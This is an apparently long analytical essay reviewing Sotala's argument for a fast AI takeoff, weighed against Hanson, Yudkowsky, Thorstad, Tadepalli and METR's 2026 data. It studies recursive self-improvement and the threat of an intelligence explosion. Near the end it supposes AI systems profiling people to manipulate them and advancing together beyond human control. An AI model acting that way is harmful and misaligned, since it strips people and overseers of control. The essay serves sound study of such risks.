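O is the effort that goes into improving the system, and R is its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. If the system works on itself, O grows with its intelligence, I. If R stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially. But if R also rises in proportion to I, because the easy improvements come first, the growth rate levels off at a constant and there is no explosion.

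Benthall then looks at how recalcitrant prediction is. An ideal predictor updates its belief in a hypothesis H after seeing data D by Bayes' rule:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) · P(H) / P(D)

A system can improve its predictions in four ways. It can apply Bayes' rule more accurately, but only until the calculation is exact. It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It could start with a better prior, P(H), the probability it gives a hypothesis before seeing any data, but it has no intelligent way to choose one without data. Or it can get better data, but it has to interact with whatever it is predicting to do so. So a system cannot improve its predictions very far by rewriting its own code, though Benthall says this is not a decisive argument against an intelligence explosion.

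The limits Benthall describes are real, but they don't show how close AI is to reaching them. Exact Bayesian calculation takes far too much computation for most real problems, so every practical system approximates it, and a better approximation can get more out of the same data. His treatment of the prior is also too strict for a system that learns many things in turn, because what it learns in one field becomes its starting point in the next, as reading music did for the children who learned a second instrument. His point about the need for data is harder to answer, and Hibbard agrees with it.

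### Learning from records

Sotala replies that learners can get feedback without live interaction. Serious chess players spend more time studying published games than playing opponents. They predict the grandmaster's next move, look it up and, if they were wrong, go back to find what they missed. This work is tiring, so people can do it only for limited periods, but an AI with enough computing power could study everything it observed this way and work through a vast number of games in parallel.

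His other example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It learned from records of human games and by playing itself, with little need for human opponents, and professionals found some of its moves creative and new. AlphaGo is better evidence for learning in less time than for learning from less data. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and within three days surpassed the version that beat Lee, but it played 4.9 million games against itself to do so. Someone who played ten games a day for 40 years would play about 146,000.

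Go also has exact rules, so a computer can simulate it perfectly. Sotala acknowledges that an AI could simulate people only as well as it already understood them, and would need outside data to find its mistakes. He thinks the internet has plenty of this data. An AI could test its predictions on videos, forums, mailing lists and social media, and supplement them with psychology papers and guides to social skills. It would need time to find, download and process this material, but it wouldn't need to spend time holding the conversations itself. He expects software security and mathematics to be similarly easy to learn without outside interaction. He grants that physics would probably need new experiments, but an AI could begin with the easier fields and might gain enough capability from them.

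Records leave out much of what experts know. The neonatal nurses in Kahneman and Klein's account used signs of infection that were missing from the medical literature, so an AI could not have learned them from the literature alone. Records also show how people responded to one another, but an agent choosing an action needs to know how people would respond to that agent. The exception for physics must also extend to much of chemistry, medicine and engineering, where the answer to a new question may not be in any record.

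Sotala concludes that interaction would not necessarily be a strong constraint on learning speed, and this is cautious enough to be consistent with these points. The preprint made a stronger claim, that we have no nontrivial lower bound on the time AI might need to become superhuman. That is plainly wrong for a field that depends on slow experiments, because the time they take sets a lower bound.

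### Data and practice in language models

Language models have since tested both halves of this argument. They are still far from learning like people in how much data they need. Yang and colleagues (2025) state in *Qwen3 Technical Report* that Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. Warstadt and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* that a child has heard under 100 million words by the age of 13. The models saw well over 100,000 times as much language. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the models cover 119 languages and dialects and more subjects than anyone could study, while a child also learns by seeing and touching. Even so, these systems became capable by using far more data than people do, which is the opposite of capability in Sotala's sense.

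A trained model can learn new things from much less data. In *Gemini 1.5*, Google's Gemini Team (2024) gave a model a grammar, a word list and some example sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model learned to translate English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. Prior knowledge again gave the model an advantage, but only enough to match a human learner.

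Changes to training can also reduce the amount of data needed. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim and colleagues (2025) combined stronger safeguards against overfitting, larger models and groups of separately trained models. They estimated that, with unlimited computing power, this combination could match their standard method using about a fifth of the data. The gain is substantial and came from in-house experiments of the kind Sotala had in mind, but the approach uses more computation and closes only a small part of the gap with children.

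AI has learned more from recorded text than Hibbard's objection would suggest. The AI forecasters that matched the best human forecasters got most of their knowledge of politics from text, without years of working in politics. For some skills, though, models also needed practice. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a model that had already learned from text and then practised on problems whose answers a program could check. Its score on a demanding mathematics contest rose from about 16% to over 70%. This practice was a form of interaction, but it was with a program, so the model did not have to wait for anything outside the computer.

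Laboratory science is slower. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis et al., 2025) describes a Google system that proposed existing drugs as treatments for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Scientists still had to test the proposals on cancer cells to find out which worked. A better learner might choose its experiments more carefully and need fewer, but it could not make the cells respond sooner.

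## Whether a fast takeoff needs new insights

An AI system that had learned all it could from existing records might still become more capable through a better design, which it might work out itself. How soon this could happen depends on what the design requires. A larger version of a known design needs more hardware and data, which people know how to get. An insight, meaning a new idea about how to build or improve a mind, might come next week or in fifty years. Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about this in 2008, and Sotala draws on one of them more than the other.

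### The 2008 debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in blog posts, which Yudkowsky's employer later collected in an e-book (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*). They agreed that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, but disagreed about how likely a single hand-coded AI was to go suddenly from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1%, and Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

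Yudkowsky's case rests on the idea that an AI could redesign its own mind. Evolution built human brains, and brains invented writing and science, but no invention has yet redesigned the brain. If an AI found a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories, and it used such an algorithm itself, it could install the new one and take on the next problem with a better mind. He compares this to a pile of uranium in which each fission sets off k more on average. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and sustains itself if k is 1 or above. He also expects some insights to make a whole range of problems easier at once, as calculus did.

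Hanson replied with the story of Douglas Engelbart, who set out in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding, and the team broke up without becoming radically more productive. Hanson's explanation is that useful tools need more than a few key insights. They also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

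Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools improved too small a part of the work. They could make it easier to copy and paste a sentence, but not to think of a good one. If a tool accounts for 5% of a team's performance, making it 50% better improves the team by 2.5%. If it accounts for half, the gain is 25%, which is much more likely to lead to the next improvement.

Hanson also distinguished a mind's architecture, its basic design, from its content, the many things it knows and can do. He compared minds to New York, which has a flawed layout. Someone could build a better-planned city elsewhere, but few people would move there, because most of what makes New York valuable is already in New York. He cited economic research that finds most innovation consists of small gains, and expected AI developers who shared such gains to outpace any developer working alone. He thought that even twenty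 deep insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness, a millionfold gain in all, would not let one AI take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that the scientific method was a master trick for acquiring content faster, and that there may be others.

### Where Sotala stands

Sotala wrote the e-book's summary of the debate, but his 2017 paper cites two works by Yudkowsky and none by Hanson. Even so, its account of expertise is close to Hanson's view of minds, because content matters a great deal if experts excel by having the right representations. Sotala describes mathematical skill largely as a library of procedures and heuristics, plus familiarity with many results. He also says that large simulations are useless until an AI has learned enough patterns to put in them.

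He disagrees with Hanson about how slowly content must accumulate. A system that learns from recorded text can absorb the work of millions of people without waiting for them to cooperate. Language models have largely confirmed this. But much of that text is available to every developer, so it gives none of them a lasting lead. Whether a developer could gain such a lead was the part of the dispute Hanson cared about most.

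Two of Sotala's other claims favour Yudkowsky. One is that a modest increase in the size of an AI's simulations could greatly increase what it can do in the world. His evidence is the superforecasters, but they may have chosen better factors rather than more of them. The other is that AI could improve its own software.

### Chimpanzee and human brains

Sotala supports the first claim with an argument from a 2013 report by Yudkowsky. Brain size responds quickly to natural selection. If human intelligence had required only a bigger brain, getting there from chimpanzee intelligence would probably have taken much less time, so evolution must also have produced better algorithms. But the human brain is only four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so steady gains in intelligence cannot always require exponentially more hardware. Sotala infers that fairly limited improvements could make an AI drastically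 more intelligent.

The fourfold figure shows less than this. Suppose that intelligence rises by one unit each time a brain doubles in size:

I = log₂(n) + c

where n is brain size and c is a constant. Humans are then two units above chimpanzees. A mind two units above humans needs a brain four times larger than ours, and the next such step needs one sixteen times larger. This is exponentially more hardware for linear gains, and it fits the figure perfectly. The comparison rules out only steeper relationships, such as one in which the step from chimpanzee to human takes a hundred times the hardware. That is still worth knowing, because a company can buy four times as many chips far more easily than evolution could enlarge a skull.

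The two halves of the argument also weaken each other. If better algorithms accounted for much of the improvement, we can't infer from the fourfold figure what extra hardware achieves alone. Brain size does seem to matter somewhat. Sotala notes in a footnote that brain-imaging studies find an average correlation of 0.4 between brain size and general intelligence.

Hanson thinks the key change behind the gap was instead that humans could save and build on knowledge that had previously died with its owner. In that case, a small change in the brain produced a large gain. AI systems cannot repeat that gain in the same form because they already start with humanity's records. Hanson asked what else minds now lose that they could keep. One possible answer is what each copy of an AI learns on the job, if engineers find a way to combine it.

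### Mathematics first

Sotala suggests that an AI might develop rapidly by first mastering mathematics, programming and theoretical computer science, then improving its own software, and then using the resulting larger simulations in other fields. Larger simulations need more hardware or more efficient software, and extra memory chips alone would not give a mind more working memory. He considers hardware progress hard to predict, but he thinks better algorithms could be achieved mostly through theoretical research. Theorem-proving programs of the time could often identify valid steps but not which ones were worth taking, so he suggests combining them with the "artificial intuition" of deep reinforcement learning.

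AI has since done much of the first part. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses a new deterministic, linear-time algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees, which connect all the points of a network with the lowest total edge weight. The algorithm settles a problem that had been open for decades. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, who posted the result, wrote that OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra had generated the main ideas, which they then verified, simplified and clarified.

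Getting from there to better AI is a bigger step. The best earlier deterministic algorithm was already so close to linear time that the new one will hardly speed up any real program. AI research is also less theoretical than Sotala's route suggests. Testing a new idea for training models usually requires training some, which takes computing power. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026). Researchers therefore also need hardware to find the better algorithms that Sotala hoped would make up for limited hardware.

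### Scaling or new ideas

Sotala ends his paper by saying that AI could grow past the human level very quickly if the missing insights amounted to enlarging its simulations and adding streams of attention, with no genuinely new ideas beyond those that had produced human-level AI. He gives this as an example, so a fast takeoff might also happen some other way, for instance if AI found new ideas quickly.

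Yudkowsky's point about chimpanzees counts against this condition, since it implies that scaling was not enough when human intelligence evolved. Scaling can also be slow because it requires making chips, constructing buildings and supplying power, unless the AI starts with spare hardware or its software becomes much more efficient.

The 2016 preprint had no such condition. Sotala based his estimate of "days or weeks" on having found no practical lower bound on the time AI would need. In the revised manuscript, where he thanks two anonymous reviewers, he writes that the speed depends on how soon better algorithms and hardware become available. He also drops a comparison between AlphaGo's training, which took perhaps a year in total, and Lee Sedol's two decades as a professional, from which he had inferred that AI might learn twenty times faster. But he strengthens one claim, writing that theoretical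 research seems to be enough to improve the software, where the preprint had said only that it "might" be.

The revised ending is better, because failing to find a lower bound does not make a short time plausible.

Yudkowsky had defended a similar timescale in the debate. A two-gigahertz processor performs about 10^15 steps in a week and 10^19 in a century. He considered the range between them a narrow target, and concluded that if AI improved itself to superintelligence at all, it would probably take either less than a week or more than a century. This would be reasonable if we knew nothing about where the answer lay in an enormous range, but an AI that has just reached human level at research would start at roughly the pace of human research, which makes months or years a natural first guess.

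### Diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that even a sustained period of accelerating growth is unlikely. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues against the claim that self-improving AI will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He says such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and gives four further reasons for doubt:

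- Good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, yielded over forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.
- One bottleneck can hold up everything else. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instant and the rest stays as it was, the whole is only ten times faster.
- Energy, money and the laws of physics eventually limit any path to better hardware.
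- Exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and similar tasks.

The second point uses the same arithmetic that Yudkowsky used against Engelbart. Yudkowsky avoids its conclusion only if AI can speed up nearly all of the work.

Thorstad also criticises Bostrom's use of Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity about every two years. Bostrom's argument depends on improvement getting easier as systems become more intelligent, and he takes Moore's law as a sign that it does. But the doublings continued from 1971 to 2014 only because the research effort behind each one rose eighteenfold over that period.

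That figure does not rule out an explosion. An eighteenfold increase is about 4.2 doublings of effort. Over the same 43 years, hardware capacity doubled about 21 times, or five times for each doubling of effort. If better chips had supplied the research effort in proportion to their capacity, progress would have sped up even as ideas got harder to find. Thorstad's strongest answer is his fourth point, because a chip with twice the transistors does not do twice the research.

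But whether progress looks linear depends on the measure. The Elo ratings used in chess and Go are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating means exponentially better odds. Thorstad also invited his opponents to name a plausible measure that shows exponential improvement, and one now exists. The evaluation group METR tracks the length of the tasks that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human, and this length has doubled every few months. This measure is closer to the ability to do research than a transistor count is, though it doesn't measure intelligence as such, and the computing power behind it has grown exponentially too.

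Yudkowsky had earlier replied that evolution's effort was roughly constant, yet each new step towards the human brain did not take ten times as long as the last. Hanson doubted that the effort was effectively constant, because evolution may have built up reusable parts that made its search more efficient.

Much of Thorstad's argument is compatible with Sotala's thesis. Thorstad allows that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Sotala claims that AI could substantially outperform people, not that it will be a thousand times more intelligent. An AI could substantially outperform people long before diminishing returns stopped its progress, though diminishing returns do make an unlimited explosion less likely.

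### A model of AI doing AI research

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, builds diminishing returns into a model of AI research:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of AI technology, R is research output and δ is a constant. If λ is below 1, researchers partly duplicate one another's work, and if β is positive, ideas get harder to find. The question is whether progress would keep accelerating with a fixed stock of computers and human researchers.

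In the model, this requires two kinds of improvement at once. AI has to do a growing share of research tasks, which Tadepalli calls "capability", using the word differently from Sotala. It also has to become more efficient at the tasks it already does. If only efficiency improves, the people doing the remaining tasks limit the pace of research. If AI only takes on more tasks, the same computing power is divided among more of them. For each kind of improvement, Tadepalli estimates a return, roughly the number of doublings that one doubling of cumulative research brings, and both returns must exceed 1.

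| Return | Central estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Share of tasks | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |

Progress kept accelerating in 49% of simulations that varied the inputs. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not a probability. The rate of efficiency gains accounts for 45% of the uncertainty, and published estimates of that rate differ tenfold.

An explosion in this sense need not be a fast takeoff. With the lower return, each 1% of additional cumulative research raises the growth rate in the model's long run by 0.07% (the return minus 1), so ten times as much cumulative research would make progress only about 17% faster. The top of the interval implies a much larger speedup. The model also counts only the computing power that runs AI researchers, not the computing power they need for experiments and for training new models. If computing power for those uses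 is the bottleneck, the estimates are too favourable to an explosion.

### Signs of a speed-up in 2026

METR (November 2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, reports that time horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. On coding and optimisation, AI usually matches or beats the skilled people METR tested. The 3.6-month doubling time is shorter than the 131 days in Tadepalli's calculation, but using it would barely change his result, because it raises a return that is already comfortably above 1.

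Faster work on individual tasks has not clearly led to faster overall progress. Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Bottlenecks would explain the lack of speed-up. If writing code were 30% of the work and became instant, the whole would go only about 1.4 times as fast. The company's account has since become less clear. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

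Kaplan writes that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent growth in what models can do, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less computing power than outsiders estimated. An estimate that Tadepalli uses attributes a smaller share, 46% of the growth in time horizons, to algorithms and the rest to computing power. By either account, AI has not advanced through scaling alone.

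But an algorithmic improvement need not be a deep insight. Tadepalli's examples are removing duplicated text from training data and better balancing a model's size against the amount of data. These look more like Hanson's small innovations than Yudkowsky's master tricks, and they fall between the two possibilities in Sotala's condition. AI also now does this kind of work well. A fast takeoff may therefore need no great new idea, provided that AI can find and test many small ones quickly, though testing is the step most likely to slow the takeoff down.

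### Other AI systems

Both versions of Sotala's paper add that many sophisticated narrow AI systems would already exist by the time a general AI arrived. Some could detect a general AI and respond to it, and others would already be profiling people to manipulate them. He calls this an important question but leaves it outside the paper's scope.

This is the closest Sotala comes to Hanson's main objection. Hanson observed that Britain started the Industrial Revolution but gained little on the rest of Western Europe, because its neighbours used the new methods too. If AI developers learn from one another as quickly, a single system is unlikely to get far ahead of the rest.

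This would not necessarily give people more time. Yudkowsky pointed out that AI systems could advance together and leave humans behind. Hanson replied that the AI systems would still need the institutions that keep the peace among them, and so would have reason not to threaten those institutions. His reply is about how AI systems would treat people after a takeoff, and does not show that the takeoff would be slower.
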